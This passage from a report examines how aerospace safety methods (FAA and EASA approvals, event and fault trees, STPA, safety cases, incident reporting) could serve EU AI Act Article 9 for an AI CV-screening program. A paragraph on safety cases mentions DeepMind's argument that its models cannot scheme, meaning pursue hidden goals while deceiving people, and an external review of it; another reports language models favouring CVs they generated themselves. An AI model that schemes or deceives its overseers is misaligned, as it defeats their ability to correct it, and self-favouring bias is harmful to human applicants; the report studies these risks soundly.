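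The best-documented case of regulatory agreement is a function that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilots. It is much more modest than visual landing guidance, which is among EASA's example uses of computer vision. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, developed the function, using a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needs far more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company took the function to the FAA.

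Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The network only gives advice, the pilots decide, and the function is at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. Collins first sent the FAA a paper covering three subjects:

- the network's structure, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how the company collected and prepared them, and the training procedure
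- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document that settles a new certification question for a particular project. The method can be used under several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. The network still had to meet the usual assurance requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report its error rate, so the case shows that a regulator can accept this kind of evidence but doesn't show how well the network performs.

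The function is also much easier to check than one that interprets camera images. Because a conventional algorithm exists, engineers could in principle use it to calculate the right answer for any flight. If the network had six inputs, such as weight and wind, and engineers divided each into ten bands, there would be a million combinations, which a computer doing 100 calculations a second could work through in under three hours. For the camera function, nobody can list all possible images of a runway, and people have to label many of the images that the company does collect.

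The function probably isn't a safety component under the AI Act, because it serves only efficiency and a bad recommendation is unlikely to endanger anyone. If it isn't, Article 108 would not require the Commission to consider Article 9 for it, and the camera company can learn little from the case about what rules based on the AI Act will require.

### The FAA roadmap and the joint standard

The Collins project follows the approach in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA starts with individual projects and uses existing rules unless they clearly don't work, whereas EASA writes general guidance first. The FAA wants companies to begin with low-risk functions and gain experience in settings such as drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft. Like EASA, it will at first approve only "learned" systems, which don't change after installation, and not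 "learning" ones. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it.

Each approach has a drawback. Companies learn early from EASA's guidance what to expect, but EASA has to write much of it before there is operational experience. The FAA learns from real products, but an agreement with one company may not help the next. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest publishing more detailed papers on common uses, which would help those later companies.

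A joint standard is supposed to align the two regulators' approaches. A working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, is writing the standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. It uses the W-shaped process and adds a layer for machine learning between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. The group planned to publish the first edition in mid-2026. That edition was to cover only levels C and D because the group's members could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work does not mention the standard.

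EASA feared that the draft would come too late to support the rules the agency has to write under the AI Act. The FAA objected that the draft concentrated on the development process and did not cover the finished network enough. The FAA wants companies to set requirements for properties they can measure, such as the expected error on new data, the confidence in that estimate, the effect of small changes in the input, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs.

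The 737 MAX supports the FAA's objection, since Boeing followed an approved process and still produced a dangerous design. But tests of the finished network can't establish very low failure rates, as the 300,000 approaches show. The camera company needs both evidence about its development process and test results, and EASA asks for both in its concept papers.

### Objections and EASA's replies

Manufacturers worry most about having to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that separate certification processes could make some AI systems too expensive to build, including ones that would improve safety. They want the regulators to accept each other's findings and run joint pilot projects. In Ryan (2026), *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, the FAA and EASA say that regular leadership reviews will track certification routes and flight deck automation,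 but this does not amount to accepting each other's AI approvals.

EASA also has to convince the people who will use these systems. In a survey it published in September 2025, around two-thirds of aviation professionals expressed reservations about the introduction of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. They named limited performance, privacy, liability and security among the risks.

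The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further, saying in Halldale's article that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA also asks for explanations, but where full insight into a network isn't possible, it expects additional safety measures instead of ruling the network out. This is more practical, because a strict ban on opaque models would exclude most neural networks, perhaps even the one that recommends cruising levels. However, it makes the additional measures very important. For example, a backup would not protect against glare from the sun if it used the same camera as the network.

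The association also wants pilots to control the data they generate. It says companies should use the data only with pilots' collective consent, and it wants an agreement to compensate pilots for the data's commercial value. EASA's comments in the article cover data quality, bias and the handling of personal data, but not payment.

The hardest disagreement is over how much authority AI should have. The association wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA responds to such concerns by limiting how critical AI systems may be, banning learning in flight and requiring that operators can safely intervene. These measures reduce the danger but don't settle the dispute, because level 2 already lets AI act under supervision and the third concept paper covers operations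 with no human present. According to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, EASA expects the first approvals no earlier than 2035 for level 2 systems and for level 3 systems that a person can still override, and in 2050 for systems that nobody can override.

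## Which aerospace methods can serve Article 9

Article 9 requires a process but does not prescribe a method, so the vendor of the CV-screening program can use methods from aerospace. The program rejects applicants who seem unqualified, and a recruiter at the employer reviews every rejection. The table shows which paragraphs of Article 9 each method could serve and what the vendor would need to use it.

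| Method | Paragraphs | What the vendor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk statements and named owners | 1, 2(a), 5 | A manager with the power to delay a release |
| Functional hazard assessment | 2(a), 2(b) | A list of the program's functions and a scale of severity |
| Fault and event trees | 2(b), 5, 8 | A measured rate for each step |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | 2(a), 2(b) | Knowledge of how employers really use the program |
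| Operating limits | 5, 6, 8 | Conditions that software can check |
| Safety case | 1, 5 | Evidence from the other methods, and a critical reader |
| Incident reporting | 2(c) | Reports from employers, and the number of applications |

### Risk statements and owners

In NASA's four-part form, the vendor's main risk would read like this:

- **Condition:** the program learned from recruiters who preferred unbroken careers.
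- **Departure from the plan:** it rejects a qualified applicant with a career gap, and the reviewer agrees.
- **Affected person:** the applicant.
- **Consequence:** she loses her chance of an interview.

This takes little effort to write, and it separates a fact about the training data, which the vendor can check now, from two events whose probabilities the vendor has to estimate. In NASA's version the third part is an asset, and replacing it with a person keeps the vendor's own losses out of the file.

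Naming a risk owner would settle who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, which Article 9(5) leaves open. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes this practice in safety-critical industries, where the risk owner either accepts a residual risk or spends more to reduce it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* has providers explain why they consider the overall residual risk acceptable, and the risk owner could sign that explanation.

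But a signature doesn't establish which risks are acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that the Act requires this judgement without fully settling the principles behind it. At NASA, an independent technical authority also signs, and somebody consents on the astronauts' behalf. The vendor's owner accepts a risk to strangers and may have a sales target to meet, so the vendor should require a second signature from someone outside the product team.

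### Functional hazard assessment

Aircraft engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The vendor could do the same before writing any code. For example, if the program stopped working on the day of a deadline and the employer looked only at the applications the program had already processed, people who applied shortly before the deadline would not be considered, and no accuracy test would reveal this hazard.

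*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines "failure" as a system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits, and notes that standards use such terms inconsistently. Under this definition, a program built to imitate past recruiters does not fail when it marks down mothers as they did. The vendor should therefore start from how the program could harm applicants, rather than from how it could depart from its specification.

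The closest published trial used a related early-stage technique, preliminary hazard analysis. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapted it to identify unfair treatment and applied it to hiring at a machinery manufacturer and a Swiss university school. Two researchers analysed each process separately, then compared their results. Both had independently found only 7 of the 15 hazards listed for the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 listed for the school.

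That overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both researchers missed. At the manufacturer, one found 9 hazards and the other found 13, with 7 in common. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations from two samples gives 9 × 13 ÷ 7, or about 17 hazards, two more than the list. For the school it gives 16 or 17, compared with the 14 on its list. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Since both researchers knew the method and some hazards are obvious to everyone, the true totals are probably higher, and one analyst working alone is clearly not enough.

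The human resources staff found the hazards relevant and most of the remedies appropriate, though only three people took part. In both organisations, nobody was explicitly responsible for checking that recruiters followed the whole procedure. The recruiters used AI mainly to write job advertisements and interview questions, so the trial provides little evidence about automated screening. An earlier exercise on a fictional AI screening process identified recruiters' overreliance on its recommendations as a hazard.

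The method is much weaker at judging whether a risk is acceptable. It rates impact from "none" to "critical" and likelihood from "rare" to "systemic", but Broccia and colleagues left calibrating these scales to later work. The method gives no number for "high", whereas aviation sets a maximum probability for each severity class. Two vendors could therefore rate the same hazard differently, and neither would know when it had reduced the risk enough.

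### An event tree for wrong rejections

An event tree starts from one event and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. For the CV program, the starting event is a qualified person applying. The program may wrongly reject her, and the reviewer may then miss the error.

| | Career gap | No gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program wrongly rejects | 7% | 4.5% | 2.5 points |
| The reviewer misses the error | 79% | 89% | – |
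| The applicant is out | 5.5% | 4% | 1.5 points |
| The same, if reviewers miss 95% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 2.4 points |

The vendor's limit for the difference between the two groups is 2 points. If reviewers came to defer to the program and missed 95% of its errors in both groups, the difference would exceed that limit even if the program's code stayed the same. About 36 additional qualified people would lose their chance each year.

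The tree also shows that the program passed because reviewers were better at spotting errors about people with gaps. They caught 21% of those errors but only 11% of the others, perhaps because the vendor had warned them about gaps. If they had missed the same share in both groups, any share above 80% would have broken the limit. The difference could shrink, so the vendor should set a threshold for the reviewers as well as for the program.

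A fault tree of the same problem would put the program and the reviewer under an AND gate. The right figure for the reviewer is the 79%, because it applies to CVs that the program has already wrongly rejected. It would be easy to use the error rate of recruiters working alone instead. If they wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants with gaps, multiplying 7% by 5% gives 0.35%, about a sixteenth of the real rate. The result is too low because the two errors are not independent. The reviewer sees the program's verdict and may distrust the same CVs. Boeing's analysis of MCAS had a similar flaw, with pilots as the backup.

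Vendors can measure the steps separately. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares gender fairness at three steps at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal: the AI's recommendations alone, recruiters' assessments of those recommendations, and the candidates recruiters then find by manual search. The same design would give a vendor a rate for each branch.

### Three attempts to put numbers on AI risk

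Probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees, fault trees and similar tools into one estimate for a whole system. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned it into a workbook for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and points of contact with the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They break a scenario into steps, for example:

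P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Few of these probabilities can be based on historical data, so assessors choose bands instead of exact values. There are six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, with most likelihood bands covering at least a factor of ten. Assessors who disagree compare their reasons and keep the highest reasonable estimate. The 2025 version was an alpha release in its first user tests, so there was no evidence yet that its estimates were accurate.

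Bands work better for rare disasters than for recruitment. A band from 1% to 10% would contain 4%, 5.5% and 7%, so the vendor couldn't use it to check a 2-point limit. The written record of assumptions would be more useful to the vendor than the score.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, concentrate on the step where people may or may not stop an error:

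Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is the severity. The middle term is the probability that a failure causes harm, like the 79% in the event tree. In the paper's invented example, a lender decides 1,000 credit applications a month, 3% of the decisions involve a failure, and each harm costs $50,000. With hardly any oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, or 25.5 cases a month. Human review cuts that to 15%, or 4.5 cases. The lender saves $1.05 million a month and spends $100,000 on reviewers.

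The result depends on reviewers catching 85% of failures. If they caught only 21%, as the CV reviewers did at their best, they would prevent fewer than two cases a month, worth $90,000, and the review would cost more than it saved. The severity figure covers the lender's fines, legal costs and reputation. The reviewers check large approvals, so nobody reviews the case of a creditworthy person whom the program refuses. For Article 9, a provider would have to replace both the severity figure and the rule for choosing which decisions to review.

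The model also assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, which excludes a program that discriminates exactly as it was trained to. Srivastava and Sah leave the empirical testing to others. Their model is still valuable because it separates the program's errors from the reviewers' errors, and a vendor that measures only accuracy would miss half of the event tree.

Article 9 requires a continuous process, and Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually from a system's behaviour in use. They divide it by source:

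R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Each source of risk gets a budget, and the method adjusts the system when the estimated risk rises. The basic version leaves out human oversight and the setting in which the system is used. If the CV reviewers began to defer to the system, the data, hardware and model would stay the same, so the method would probably miss the change or attribute it to the wrong source. Banerjee and Raju call their division of risk into sources a first approximation that developers can extend. They prove guarantees under stated assumptions and illustrate the method with an example, but they don't test it on a system in use. Automatic adjustments could count as substantial modifications under the Act unless the vendor had planned them in its first conformity assessment.

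### System-theoretic process analysis

An event tree can include the probability that a reviewer misses an error without explaining why she does. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for the explanation. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it covers unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. The analysis has four steps:

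1. Name the losses to prevent. For the vendor, one is a qualified applicant losing her chance. (*E-LENS* (2025), on AI ethics, lists loss of fairness as a possible loss.)
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who directs or corrects whom and what feedback they get. The recruiter can correct the program, and her manager sets her workload.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, which are actions or omissions that could lead to a loss.
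4. Work out the scenarios in which they would happen.

In the third step, analysts go through standard ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the action "overturn a rejection", the vendor might write:

| How it is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The recruiter approves a wrong rejection |
| Harmful when given | She rescues only applicants from her old university |
| Too late | She overturns it after the employer has filled the job |
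| Stopped too soon | She checks carefully for a month, then approves in bulk |

The second row is easy to forget. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, including harm that human intervention may cause. Reviewers can also become too dismissive of a system's advice. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) examines a system that recommends landing sequences for aircraft and warns that people who repeatedly get poor advice from it may start ignoring it.

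In one scenario for the last row, the manager rewards recruiters for closing cases and never learns how many rejections were wrong. The vendor could provide this feedback in a monthly report on the test CVs that reviewers wrongly left rejected. STPA can therefore reveal measures the vendor can take to address problems that seemed to be the employer's responsibility.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied STPA to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight people from the municipality, ombudsman services and civil-society groups took part in the study. Six of them annotated a map of the system, and the researchers used the results for the full analysis.

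In the main scenario, Avola uses outdated records and wrongly recommends a refusal, and the caseworker approves it. A participant from a civil-society group suggested that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification whenever they depart from the recommendation. The analysis then followed the citizen's complaint. According to the municipality's own rights assessment, nobody tracked error rates because errors were too marginal to quantify. Staff might therefore settle complaints one at a time and never notice a pattern. A fault tree of the software alone would not have revealed this problem.

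The scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues didn't observe how often caseworkers approve wrong recommendations. They also didn't involve the developers. Avola applies legal rules that people wrote, so the study doesn't test STPA on a trained model. The ombudsman staff contributed least to the maps and said their own work was about the human interest, which they called a completely different way of thinking.

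STPA would work well for finding hazards and foreseeable misuse under paragraph 2, but it produces no probabilities, so the vendor would still need the event tree to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

### Operating limits

The vendor could use aviation's operational design domain and restrict the program to office jobs and to the languages covered by its tests. Blocking other vacancies would have prevented the warehouse problem. The restriction is a design measure under paragraph 5, and it also defines the conditions in which paragraph 6 requires consistent performance.

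*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds probabilities to the limits, so that test results are statistically valid for real operation. In one example, a risk analysis estimates how many people will be on railway tracks over a given number of operating hours, and the safety requirements set the percentage that the system must recognise. For the CV program, the model would include the share of applicants with gaps, 10% for office jobs and 30% for the warehouse. It would also need the share with combinations, such as a gap and a foreign degree, because separate estimates are valid only if the causes of failure are independent.

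A camera system can check visibility, but no sensor can tell that a career is unlike those in the tests. The program might wrongly assess an applicant who mixed freelance work with caring for a parent, even if the applicant meets every written limit. The limits can also cause harm. If the program does not process CVs in unfamiliar formats and the employer ignores those applicants, many of the people excluded may be foreigners, so every application outside the limits has to go to a person.

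### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The vendor's main claim might be that the residual risk is acceptable when employers use the program for office jobs and review every rejection. Claims about the program's error rate, the reviewers and the blocked vacancies would support it, each backed by test results. Writing the argument down would expose assumptions, such as that recruiters have two minutes for each review, and would provide much of the proof that the technical documentation must contain.

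*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of argument, three of which the vendor might try:

| Argument | The vendor's version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The estimated residual risk is below the limit | Somebody has to justify the limit |
| Guideline | The vendor followed a recognised framework | Boeing followed an approved process too |
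| Comparison | The program is no worse than recruiters | The recruiters were the source of the bias |

Only the first directly addresses paragraph 5. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set the limits and developers prove that they meet them, as in nuclear power and aviation. The proposal concerns advanced AI that poses risks to whole societies. One of its illustrative limits is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI causes a widespread and significant increase in discrimination in hiring or another important field. A single vendor can't derive its 2-point limit from this one, but Article 9 already puts the same burden of proof on the vendor.

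A safety case should be judged by the criticism it has survived, because the people who write it choose the evidence. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving people. The company listed several "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The review suggests that outside reviewers assess the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's assessment. For a recruitment vendor, inviting such a reviewer would normally be voluntary.

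### Incident reporting

Aviation has mandatory reports like those under Article 73, but it also collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. In the US, pilots and others can send these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that people don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator. Srivastava and Sah note that AI in healthcare and content moderation has less standardised equivalents.

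For the CV program, a near miss is a wrong rejection that the reviewer overturns. Reviewers catch about 60 a year, counting both groups. If they began to miss 95% of wrong rejections, they would catch about 24. An employer that saw only the falling number might conclude that the program had improved. The vendor needs test CVs to tell whether the program is making fewer errors or reviewers are missing more of them, and it needs the number of applications to turn any count into a rate.

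Confidential reports could also explain the numbers. A recruiter who has 30 seconds for each review may not want to tell her manager or the vendor, but she might tell a neutral body that protected her identity. The AI Act doesn't create such a body for near misses, though vendors could fund one together. Reports would help with paragraph 2(c), but they would never give a complete count, because incident databases tend to capture the most visible cases. Srivastava and Sah also propose that every report record how automated the system was at the time, a detail missing from most AI incident classifications.

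### Objections and replies

Critics of applying aerospace methods to AI point out that AI errors are systematic, so a program makes the same mistake about the same CV wherever it runs. If five employers each wrongly rejected an applicant with a gap in her CV 5.5% of the time, independently, all five would reject her about once in two million cases. If all five use the same program and it treats her CV the same way each time, the probability is 7% × 0.79⁵, or about 2%, even with five independent reviewers.

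Using different models may not help either. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer CVs they generated themselves, even when the quality is the same. The bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82% across major models, so a second model would be a poor backup for an applicant who wrote her own CV.

This objection applies only to multiplying failure probabilities without checking that the failures are independent, a mistake aviation engineers already avoid by searching for common causes. Finding a backup that fails differently from the program is harder, because the obvious candidate is a person who can see the program's output and may be influenced by it.

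Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that classical methods assume engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail, which isn't possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments. Wisakanto and colleagues add that nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Both papers are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and Jackson and colleagues exclude algorithmic bias from their scope. These objections apply less to a CV program, which has one purpose and few possible outputs, and whose vendor can measure the error rate of the whole program. They would apply much more if the vendor replaced it with a general-purpose agent that wrote to applicants and arranged interviews.

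Software also changes faster than aircraft. With weekly updates, each version would screen only about 19 qualified applicants with gaps and, at the expected rate, wrongly reject one of them, which is too little data to detect a problem. With quarterly updates, each version would screen 250, just enough to check the 8% limit. The vendor can therefore keep using the method by releasing updates less often, or by testing each update on new CVs before release. Either would cost money, and urgent security fixes would need a separate process.

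An event tree can estimate how often qualified people in each group are rejected, which lawyers need to know for a discrimination claim. It can't determine whether a rejection infringes a right, because rights don't have failure rates as pumps do.

The objection about institutions is harder to answer, because aviation's methods depend on shared accident data and a regulator that can refuse a certificate, while recruitment vendors assess themselves. Irigoyen and colleagues found that methods for assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or limited to one field, without thorough testing in different organisations. Srivastava and Sah would want more than 500 incidents to test their own model properly, including at least 75 from systems with little automation.

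Vendors can use hazard assessment and STPA now because neither needs accident statistics. Numerical limits do need such data. The British regulators who set the limit for Concorde started from a known accident rate, but a regulator of hiring software would first have to find out how often recruiters working without the software wrongly reject qualified people.
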